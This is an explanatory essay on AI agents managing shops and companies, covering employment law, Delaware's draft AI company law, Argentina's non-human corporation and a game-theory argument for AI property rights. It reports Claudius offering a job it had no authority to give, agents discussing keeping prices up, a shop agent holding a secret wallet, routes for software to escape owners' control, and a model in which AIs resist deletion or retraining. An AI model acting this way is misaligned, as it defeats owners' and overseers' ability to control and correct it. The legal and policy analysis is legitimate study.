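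Andon Labs employs Luna's staff directly and guarantees their wages, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The company chose to provide this protection. In September, it opened Pion, the software behind its shops, to outside businesses through a waiting list. Pion gives agents access to email, phone and banking. Its customers may be less careful with their staff than Andon Labs, which studies AI safety.

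### Hiring through a marketplace

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills, location and hourly rate for AI agents to search. An agent can book someone to photograph a shopfront, for example, and pay when the photo arrives.

The site advertised tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, but signing up is free and shows only that someone would like to be paid. If 10,000 people register, agents post 200 tasks and 50 of those tasks end in payment, at most one registered person in 200 has earned anything. The number of paid tasks matters most, but it can also mislead, because a human may have written a task and used an agent only to post it, or a start-up may have paid for a stunt to get into the news.

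Completed tasks would also need sorting by whether the operator or the agent decided to have them done, which can't be determined from sign-ups and listings. If an operator tells its agent to have a parcel collected, the agent is passing on an errand. If the agent was told only to run a shop and decides by itself that it needs a photograph, it is acting much more like a manager.

### A labour market made of agents

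Marketplaces like this may also match AI agents with other AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AI-Work, a simulation of such a market that resembles a freelancing website where every worker is an AI agent.

Each worker has a hidden skill level and a public reputation for every type of task. In each round it either bids for jobs or trains. Training closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and perfect skill, so a worker at 0.50 rises to 0.55, but it earns nothing that round. The platform ranks the bids for a job with this formula, plus some random noise:

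score = reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4

If a worker with a reputation of 0.8 bids the full $100 budget for a job, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid less than about $65 to beat it. If the rival bids $60, the first worker can win the job back by bidding $92. A good reputation therefore lets a worker charge much more, but the worker needs to know roughly what its rivals charge to make the most of it.

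Chiu and colleagues ran two versions of the market, one in which workers saw the winning prices from the previous round and one in which they didn't. When prices were public, winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when they were hidden. Workers also tended to train less when they could see prices, since bidding low won jobs sooner than improving a skill did. Workers in AI-Work had no way to talk to each other, and competition pushed prices down, whereas the models in Vending-Bench, which could email each other, discussed keeping prices up.

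When pay depended on the quality of the work rather than being a flat fee, the benefit to clients roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Workers also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

Eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies, and most of the models beat both. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged only 55% of the budget. GPT-5 charged 74% of the budget and won far fewer of its bids, yet GPT-OSS-120B earned just 3% more in total, probably for much more work.

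That would be a poor strategy if agents had to pay for computing, but AI-Work leaves out that cost. This is the main reason to be careful with its wage results. A real agent that bids less than its computing cost loses money on every job, which puts a floor under prices. In Restrepo's model of an automated economy, computing cost also caps what a human can earn for the same work. A simulation without this cost can show which way public prices push wages, but not how far wages would fall.

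AI agents can also take several jobs at once, which people rarely can. In a version with 100 workers that acted at random, this let the workers with the best reputations take most of the work when there was only one type of task. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one worker has everything, was 0.70. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of task, because different workers could lead in different types.

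Chiu and colleagues call their market a stylised testbed and warn against using its numbers as forecasts. In the main experiments, nobody does the work, and the program draws a quality score from the worker's hidden skill. The market has no disputes, no checks on finished work and no secret deals between workers. It also has no humans, so it can't show what happens to a person who bids against these agents. Chiu and colleagues think open bidding and flat fees could put more pressure on human pay if real markets behaved the same way, which is plausible but untested.

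### Who the employer is

Human workers have legal protections that programs don't, and someone must be responsible for providing them. At Andon Market, that is Andon Labs, which signed the employment contracts. Luna couldn't be legally responsible even if it had signed them. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US law on minimum wages and overtime, places its duties on employers, which must be persons, such as individuals, partnerships or companies.

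A company can become an employer without meaning to, because under the same Act, employing someone includes allowing them to work. During Project Vend, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius offered that employee a job as its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. If an outsider had taken the job and guarded the fridge for a week, and Anthropic had knowingly allowed it, Anthropic might well have owed that person at least the minimum wage.

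Workers whose manager is software have one fewer person to pursue for unpaid wages. US courts have sometimes held company officers personally liable for unpaid wages if they controlled the workers' pay and hours, so a clerk whose employer runs out of money may be able to claim from the person who ran the business. Luna has no money and can't be sued, so the clerk would have to show that a human at the company was really in control.

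In California, an employer must pay a dismissed worker's final wages immediately, and a wilful delay can cost up to 30 days' extra pay. If an agent dismisses a worker on Friday night and the only human who can run the payroll is away until Monday, the company breaks the rule on immediate payment.

Safety duties also stay with the employer. US employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If a barista at a California café got burned following advice about the eggs from an agent like Mona, the café couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The café's compulsory insurance would normally cover the barista's treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, the barista usually couldn't sue the café, but could still sue another company, such as the one that supplied the agent.

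As with the wholesaler whose software noticed a mistaken order, it is unclear whether the law would treat an employer as knowing what a worker told only its software. Luna may reply politely to a clerk who reports a frayed cable and then lose track of the report, as it did with its attendance policy. The company would probably still be liable, because safety regulators can also act against an employer that should have known of a hazard, but the cable would remain unrepaired. Staff with an AI manager need a human they can call, and an employer that doesn't provide one endangers them and exposes itself to liability.

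Discrimination law applies to an employer's decisions whether a person or a program makes them. The software's supplier may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's case to proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens applicants, on the theory that the company, not its program, had acted as the employers' agent. Some of Luna's applicants may not have known that an AI interviewed them, and applicants who don't know this are unlikely to bring such a case.

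European law gives workers more say over the decision itself. EU data protection rules generally give people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects that a machine makes alone. If Mona dismissed a worker in Stockholm without any human involvement, the dismissal would be hard to defend. A newer EU directive requires a human to make any decision to end a platform worker's contract or close their account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Neither rule helps workers much if the human approves every recommendation in two seconds.

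Someone hired through RentAHuman is in a weaker position because most of these protections cover only employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer can show that it doesn't control how the work is done, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of that kind. A photographer who takes one picture of a shopfront for an agent would probably count as a contractor, but a person who works behind the counter for 40 hours a week and follows an agent's messages would not, whatever the website calls the arrangement.

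If the shop agent with the secret wallet hired someone to collect its kettles, the worker, like the wholesaler, might have nobody to sue. Payment in advance would secure the worker's wages but wouldn't cover an injury, such as a broken leg.

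## Companies with an AI agent as manager

Andon Labs is legally responsible for the shop that Luna manages. The law could instead recognise an AI agent as the manager of a company. The company would own the shop's stock, and the wholesaler, the landlord or an injured worker could sue it. Some lawyers have argued since 2014 that US law already permits this, and proposals in Delaware and Argentina would permit it explicitly.

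### Routes under existing law

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described the best-known route in articles from 2014 and 2015. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC, called members, are not personally liable for its debts, and they can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
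2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The program still owns nothing, but the LLC can own property and make contracts, and no human has a member's right to overrule the program. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule isn't on the list, so the founder can remove that rule before she resigns.

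The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes this way. He may well be right, since the 90 days seem meant for finding a new owner, not for running the company without one. No court is known to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. Such a company would also struggle to open a bank account, because the bank would ask which human controls it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). The title is his term for legal entities without a human controller. He argues that most company forms in most countries would allow them. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company that meets resistance in one place can move its registration elsewhere. Because states compete for registrations, LoPucki doubts that any could effectively forbid algorithmic control. He expects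 such entities to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. His argument, too, is based on the text of statutes and not on a court ruling.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2023 essay in *Science*. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, summarise the essay as claiming that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. A founder who relied on this claim would risk a judge deciding that the lack of a clear prohibition does not amount to permission.

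Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several states have also passed laws for businesses that run partly on blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO's members usually vote with digital tokens, and blockchain programs called smart contracts carry out the results. Founders could at first choose management by algorithm alone, but a 2022 amendment gave management to the members, either alone or together with the smart contracts.

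A Wyoming DAO company therefore has human or corporate owners like any other LLC. Its smart contracts are much simpler than an AI agent. They might release 500 dollars to a wholesaler once a vote passes, but they wouldn't choose the wholesaler. The best-known US rulings concern DAOs that never registered as companies. In 2023, for example, a federal judge in California let victims of a hack argue that holders of the bZx DAO's voting tokens were general partners and so each personally liable. The ruling is a good reason for a DAO to register as a company, but it doesn't show how a court would treat a registered one.

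### Who does what in a Delaware AIC

Delaware's proposal began with a 2025 resolution that asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. One chapter creates the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and the other creates a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms try something new under supervision and with some rules relaxed.

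An AIC has exactly one member, which owns the company and designates an AI agent as its manager. No human can hold that job permanently. If the agent stops serving as manager, the member must run the company until it appoints another AI agent, which it must do within 30 days. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision, so a program that chose its own goals would not qualify.

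Ordinarily, only a person can be a legal agent, so the draft declares the manager an agent of the AIC and counts an AI agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager. This gives the AI agent authority but no property. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) misleadingly describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, when the entity belongs to the member.

The company can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and can do whatever is necessary or convenient within a written statement of purpose. Under the text, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could do almost anything in business, including filing and defending lawsuits. If a wholesaler took the shop's money and sent no kettles, the agent could complain by email, but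 the member would have to file any lawsuit.

The member can also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The operating agreement must summarise these, but the member has to amend it only if the summary becomes wrong. In practice, a member that rents a model from a developer can change the model's instructions and tools but not its weights.

Every action by the manager needs a signed record, which can be electronic, and the member can read all of these records. The sandbox rules require the member to keep them for at least two years after the test ends. Most small businesses write down far less, and the records would help a court reconstruct why an agent placed a large order. But the agent writes the record of its own conduct, and Luna lost track of an attendance policy that it had written itself. A member would therefore be wise to keep a separate log of payments and messages.

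Only the member, who owns the AIC, can receive its surplus. The draft defines a distribution as a transfer of property from the AIC to its member, and either the agent or the member can decide to make one. Otherwise, an agent might reinvest every year's profit and leave the owner with a claim but no money. The owner can prevent this by ordering a payout, provided the company keeps enough capital afterwards.

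Two provisions block the methods that Bayern and LoPucki described. An AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement may not change this rule. An AIC also may not be a member of another AIC, which prevents two AICs from owning each other, the obvious alternative to a memberless company.

However, the second provision has a gap. Suppose an ordinary Delaware LLC is the member of an AIC, and the AIC buys that LLC from its human owners. The two companies now own each other, and the agent that manages the AIC also controls the only party entitled to replace it. Neither company is an AIC owned by an AIC, so nothing in the draft plainly forbids the purchase if it falls within the statement of purpose. The officials running the sandbox could still close the AIC, but only if they noticed the purchase. Requiring every AIC to ultimately have a human owner would be safer.

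The test would also be narrower than most descriptions suggest. The company chapter allows an individual to be a member, but the sandbox accepts only entities as applicants, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Counterparties, the only parties with whom an AIC may test its business, must also be entities. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell kettles to a café that is a company but not to an individual customer. The drafters may not have meant this, since they also require AICs to tell counterparties where to send consumer complaints.

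### What the company knows

When a seller's software detects that an order is probably a mistake, ordinary law is unclear on whether the seller also counts as knowing it. For AICs, section 81-103 of the draft presumes that both the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

If the kettle wholesaler were an AIC and its agent logged that an order for 1,000 was probably an error, the wholesaler could hardly claim it didn't know. The buyer would then have a good chance of escaping the order under the law of mistake. Similarly, if a clerk told an AIC's agent about a frayed cable, the company would be presumed to know about it even if the agent never passed the message on.

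The words "can derive" cover far more than what a human manager knows, which is limited to what she has learned and still remembers. A large AI model could derive an enormous number of facts if asked the right question, such as that a kettle's wiring is unsafe. A company could therefore be presumed to know of a danger that its agent had never considered. The company could normally rebut such a presumption, but the draft gives no guidance on how. A member that rents a closed model may not even know what it was trained on.

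The rule on intent is more conventional. The draft presumes that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A claimant therefore does not have to prove what a program intended, which may be impossible. An AIC whose agent told buyers that untested kettles had passed safety tests would have trouble arguing that software cannot intend to deceive.

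Neither presumption applies to the member. The agent's knowledge counts as the company's, but anyone seeking to hold the member responsible has to show what the member itself knew or should have known.

### The capital test

Giving a company an AI manager does its creditors little good if the company is empty. The draft therefore requires the member to put in enough cash, or assets close to cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and to keep it so. Under section 81-102, the company must pass all five parts of a test:

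- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its kind of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount.
- Its cash and cash equivalents are at least equal to that minimum amount.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is 100,000 dollars, which would exclude the small shop with 10,000 in the bank. A larger kettle business has assets of 500,000 dollars and liabilities of 380,000. Its liabilities plus the minimum come to 480,000, so it passes the fourth part with 20,000 to spare. But if only 90,000 of its assets is cash and the rest is kettles and equipment, it fails the fifth part. The member could fix this by adding 10,000 dollars in cash, or the agent could sell some kettles.

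| Situation | Assets | Liabilities plus minimum | Cash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trading | 500,000 | 480,000 | 150,000 | Passes both numerical parts |
| Too much money in stock | 500,000 | 480,000 | 90,000 | Fails on cash |
| New liability of 300,000 | 500,000 | 780,000 | 150,000 | Fails on assets |

The same test limits payouts. In normal trading, the AIC could distribute a little under 20,000 dollars before its assets fell too low. If the member knowingly took 50,000 dollars, it would have to return the excess.

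Money in a crypto wallet probably wouldn't count towards the cash requirement. The draft defines cash as money, currency or an unrestricted balance in a deposit account, and cash equivalents as certain short-term securities. So an agent that earned all its income in stablecoins would have to convert some of it to dollars. Yet Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, has publicly welcomed the idea of a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Spotlight Delaware reports that when the billionaire Mark Cuban proposed this on social media in April, Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative.

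### How far the owner's protection goes

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the member is protected from the AIC's debts unless the member underfunds the company or uses it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The rules in the Delaware General Assembly draft are more complicated, and the differences determine who would pay for a serious accident.

Section 81-303(a) contains the general liability shield, which is like any LLC's. The AIC's debts are its own, and the member isn't liable for them merely for being the member. Failing the capital test does not remove this protection.

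Section 81-303(c) adds a second protection that does depend on capital. People who cannot collect from a company sometimes argue that its owner should pay because the company was only the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act in question, neither argument is enough by itself to make the member liable.

Suppose the kettle business sells a faulty kettle to a café when it has 90,000 dollars in cash, and the café burns down. The second protection has lapsed, so the café's owner can try both arguments against the member. She still has to win one of these arguments, because the 10,000 dollar shortfall does not automatically make the member liable. If the sale had happened a week earlier, with 110,000 dollars in cash and the other parts of the test satisfied, neither argument would have made the member liable, even if the AIC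 had spent everything by the time of the trial.

However much capital the AIC has, the member is liable if the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Wilful" covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. A member can also be liable under other law for its own conduct. For example, a claimant could sue a member for carelessness if it gave a purchasing agent no spending limit and ignored repeated warnings.

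The member's duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised may matter more than any of these exceptions. The member has to make further contributions whenever they are necessary for this, and section 81-403 lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty.

If the café wins 300,000 dollars, the AIC then owes 680,000 in total and has assets of 500,000. With an ordinary LLC, the creditors would receive at most 74 cents on the dollar if they all ranked equally. But to be adequately capitalised again, the AIC needs more than 780,000 dollars in assets, so the member has to add slightly over 280,000, which leaves enough to pay every creditor in full. On this reading, the general shield protects the member very little, because almost any large debt of the AIC creates a debt from the member to the AIC, which the café can collect.

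A member could reasonably reply that the general shield excludes liability "by way of contribution or otherwise", and that an owner who must cover every loss doesn't have limited liability in any useful sense. A member can also dissolve the AIC at any time, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the duty to top up continues afterwards. The café would answer that the duty arose as soon as the AIC fell short, and that lawmakers had no reason to let creditors enforce a duty that owners could cancel. A court could reasonably choose either reading, so the drafters should settle the matter before anyone relies on the shield.

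Whatever a court decides, a creditor can collect only from a member that has money. In the sandbox the member must be an entity, but it could be a newly formed LLC. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but nothing in the draft requires the member to stay that way. The top-up rule could therefore cost a wealthy parent company a great deal but cost nothing to a parent without assets, so careful owners would have a reason to use a parent without assets. The committee that approves applicants could prevent this by requiring them to keep money in the parent or provide a guarantee.

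### A two-year test

An AIC would have 24 months to complete its test. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it. If the kettle business had given its customers a five-year guarantee, the member would have to keep honouring it or arrange for someone else to.

A committee of ten voting members would decide who gets in. The Secretary of State would chair it, and its members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. Each of the three could designate someone to serve instead. Applicants would list the state laws they want to be exempt from. They couldn't be exempted from criminal or consumer protection law, and the agency in charge of a rule could refuse to waive it. Two members of the body that developed the proposal, including its chair, Patrick Callahan, could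 not tell Spotlight Delaware which rules applicants might want to avoid.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that it has a liability shield, when the test will end, how to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. A counterparty that goes ahead agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a respected business court. But a Californian wholesaler owed 500 dollars would probably drop the claim rather than sue there. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is also awkward, because appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice sits.

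The state can end a test quickly. The Secretary of State, as administrator, can suspend or revoke an AIC's authorisation and order it to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the law, is about to break it, or has gone beyond the approved test. The member can appeal only to the committee that the Secretary chairs. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is underfunded or acting unlawfully.

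Each applicant must also swear that it has the technical means to shut down its agent. Dissolving the company deals with its contracts and assets but doesn't stop the software. Unless someone shuts it down, a kettle agent with its own copy of the card details could keep placing orders in the name of a company that no longer exists.

### Objections and replies

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever legislators do. They say a legal form makes an agent's conduct visible and gives claimants a specific entity to sue, while a ban would push the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks. Spotlight Delaware reports that Callahan made a similar case at a committee meeting in June, saying that agents already carry out transactions and nobody is clearly accountable when a transaction goes wrong.

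This argument supports having rules more than it supports having this kind of company. An operator who wants to avoid the courts will not apply to a programme that requires capital, disclosure and a signed record of every act. Most applicants will be firms that are subject to the courts anyway, and the law already holds operators responsible for most of what their agents do.

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, said in WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* that the state has no "overarching regulatory plan" for the damage AI-run companies might cause. The text partly supports his view. It has detailed rules for admitting and closing companies, but it lets the Secretary of State set the amount of capital and does not require liability insurance. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC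 could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could, but said he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world. The committee's power to refuse such an application is a more convincing safeguard than his belief that no company would submit one.

David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. That is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's statement to Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be a company's incentive to enter the sandbox. He compared the shield to the protection any LLC offers.

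The comparison with an ordinary LLC supports the first half of Hoffman's criticism more than the second. An operator can form an LLC today, name herself as manager and let an AI agent make the decisions. She would get the general liability shield without having to meet a state-set capital minimum, keep a log or face a presumption about what her software knows. The AIC would add the extra protection in section 81-303(c), possible exemptions from regulation and a legally recognised AI manager. For most small businesses, these benefits don't seem worth the added requirements. But creditors would often be better off dealing with an AIC, because it has to keep money in the bank.

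Other critics disagree about how strong the shield is. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*. *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the shield would protect owners as intended. The top-up rule partly supports Lipton's doubt, and the possibility of an empty parent company partly supports Baker's criticism. Jenkins objects more bluntly, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

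The proposal's origins have also caused concern. Norm Ai, which Nay founded and runs, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework and sells software that encodes laws and regulations in AI systems. Delaware's Department of State wouldn't tell WHYY whether it was paying the company or what agreements the two had. Nay's co-author, Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but the official who judges whether the test has succeeded should not also be its leading advocate.

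Delaware has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". The gain would be small at first, since at the draft's annual tax of 1,000 dollars, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to increase its income from company taxes and fees by 1%. Even so, the hope of new income gives the state a reason to keep its rules attractive, as LoPucki described. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, argues instead that the state's leading position would make it irresponsible to ignore the idea.

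On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry and asked Governor Meyer for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer complained of a "lack of transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

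Comer has a point about transparency. Records that firms submit to the sandbox would be exempt from public records requests, as Quinn also emphasises. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional. Legislators are supposed to use the results to decide whether to make AICs permanent, and outside researchers would have no way to check the committee's account of the tests. The exemption would help firms protect trade secrets, and the state could still share records with other regulators.

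As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill. Legislators expect to consider it after they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the elected members of each house.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's May 2026 bill for a "non-human corporation" differs from Delaware's draft mainly in making shareholders optional. If a shop without shareholders made an annual profit of 6,000 dollars, no person would receive it. The money would stay in the corporation for the AI agent to spend on inventory or computing.

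The bill would reportedly also keep humans involved by requiring a human representative and giving the promoter, the party that sets up the corporation, unlimited liability. If a kettle fire cost 300,000 dollars and the corporation had only 50,000, the promoter would owe the other 250,000. Under Delaware law, the owner has limited liability and receives the profit, whereas the promoter of an Argentine corporation without shareholders would bear the losses without a shareholder's claim on the profit.

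Few people would become promoters on those terms without some other benefit, such as fees for supplying the AI model, unless they were too poor for the liability to matter. Unlimited liability protects victims only if the promoter has assets or insurance, and Delaware's top-up rule has the same weakness. The representative's role matters just as much, since someone who only signs forms and receives letters lacks the real control that comes with being able to dismiss the agent.

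President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have clashed over the idea. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari had already asked what would stop AIs from incorporating and then donating to politicians who would expand their rights. That worry applies much more to a non-human corporation without shareholders than to an AIC, because no owner could withdraw the money before the AI donated it.

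### Managers and owners

The four tests for an economic principal separate these forms more clearly than their names do.

| Form | Who holds the assets | Who decides | Who keeps the surplus | Who answers for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC, if valid | LLC | Program | LLC | LLC, up to its assets |
| Wyoming DAO company | Company | Members, with or without smart contracts | Members, through the company | Company, up to its assets |
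| Delaware AIC | AIC | Agent, unless the member or the state steps in | Member, through the AIC | AIC, and the member at least in some cases |
| Argentine corporation without shareholders | Corporation | Agent, subject to the representative's powers | Corporation | Corporation and promoter |

Of the four, only Delaware's published text expressly makes an AI agent the manager and the company's legal agent. It also keeps the agent furthest from ownership. The member can change the agent, take the surplus and close the company, so the member keeps residual control unless the two companies end up owning each other.

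The memberless LLC comes closest to making a program an owner. The program decides how to use the company's assets and surplus, and there are no members to dismiss it. The Argentine corporation could come just as close if its representative had little power. In both cases the company would hold the property, and giving property rights to the software itself would be a further step.

A program in charge of a memberless LLC would still be easier to control than the shop agent with the secret wallet. A court that ruled against the LLC could order its bank to pay or appoint someone to take over its property, without needing the program's cooperation. The program could avoid this by moving the LLC's money into a wallet that only it had the key to, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having a company, such as a bank account and credit from suppliers.

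## Should AI systems hold property and contract rights themselves?

Suppose the shop's operator promises the AI agent a tenth of the year's profit, 600 dollars, to spend on computing for any purpose it likes. The agent meets its targets, but the operator keeps the money. The agent has no legal claim because it can't make a contract or own the money. Putting the shop in a company with an AI manager doesn't help, since the company would own the money. Some legal scholars want to give AI systems contract and property rights directly, while several US states have passed or proposed laws to prevent this.

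### Personhood comes in pieces

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) sets out the two main theories of what a legal person is. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so almost anything could become one. Under the bundle theory, which the legal philosopher Visa Kurki developed in a 2019 book, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, and an entity can have some without the others. For example, a child can own a house but can usually back out of a contract, and a corporation can own property and sue but can't vote.

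In a 1992 law review article, Lawrence Solum asked separately whether an AI program could serve as a trustee, who manages money for someone else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. The trustee question is largely practical. For example, a program has no money to compensate people for its mistakes, but insurance could cover them. The constitutional question depends much more on what kind of being the program is.

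There are two reasons to give anything a right. Corporations can own property because this is useful to people, and a legislature can change the terms when the arrangement stops being useful. An infant has a right not to be harmed for the infant's own sake, whether or not anyone else benefits.

Whether AI systems have that second kind of claim is uncertain. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Even if they do, they would not necessarily be entitled to own property. A being that can suffer first needs protection from cruelty, and animals have some of that protection without owning anything. The best-developed case for AI property rights therefore doesn't rely on consciousness.

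### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans should protect themselves by giving advanced AI systems private rights. They consider AI with roughly human ability and goals that partly conflict with ours. It can anticipate what others will do, and it has moderate power, meaning humans can't reliably control it and it can't reliably defeat them.

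Under current law, the developer owns such a system and may delete or retrain it. The developer has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. But an AI that foresees deletion has good reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals afterwards. Police and courts would side with the owner, so the AI would face opposition from far more people than the developer's staff.

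Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs, much as theorists of war treat each country as one player. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides would aim for a permanent result, because an opponent that recovers can strike back. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

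| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are schematic, but their order matters. A successful attack wins the other side's resources but destroys some of them, and attacking is better than being attacked. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets 1,000 when both could have had 3,000.

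Threatening the AIs with punishment changes nothing here, because they already expect to be deleted. A right not to be deleted has slightly more effect. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, but less harshly. In one version, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500, which both sides prefer to war.

But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up 1,000 to make obedience as good as war for the AIs. That leaves humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone, so they have no reason to make the bargain. Humans also lose whatever the AIs gain from such a right, so the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it eventually.

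### How small trades change the game

Humans and AIs can't rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a war. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use on its own goal.

Without enforcement, each of these trades is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. A cheat who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, both end up with 2, so each side does better by keeping its word.

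A successful attack yields a one-time payoff of 5,000, while each trade yields only 3. But trade can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

War remains possible even then. If humans attack, the AIs are still better off attacking than trading, so each side has to believe that the other will hold back. How confident it must be depends on the payoffs. A side that expects 2,000 trades, worth 6,000, should trade if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. With 3,000 trades the threshold falls to 20%, but with the bare minimum of 1,667 it is 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while they could still make AIs work for nothing, because giving up that advantage is a more convincing signal than a promise.

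Contract rights are only worth having if an AI also has property rights and the right to sue for deliberate harm, which is part of tort law. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could take its earnings as soon as it was paid. If it couldn't sue for deliberate harm, the people it bargained with would be free to destroy it for refusing their terms. Corporations already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because these rights would make AIs' power harder to judge or let it grow faster. They make no strong prediction about political rights such as voting.

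### How much the game depends on

The model implicitly assumes that a side that trades for years and then attacks loses its earlier earnings and ends up with 5,000 in total. A real attacker would probably keep most of those earnings. In the paper's worked example, each side earns 4 a round from trade and 10 from a surprise attack, so three rounds of trade bring 12. But a side that traded for two rounds, kept its 8 and then attacked would have 18.

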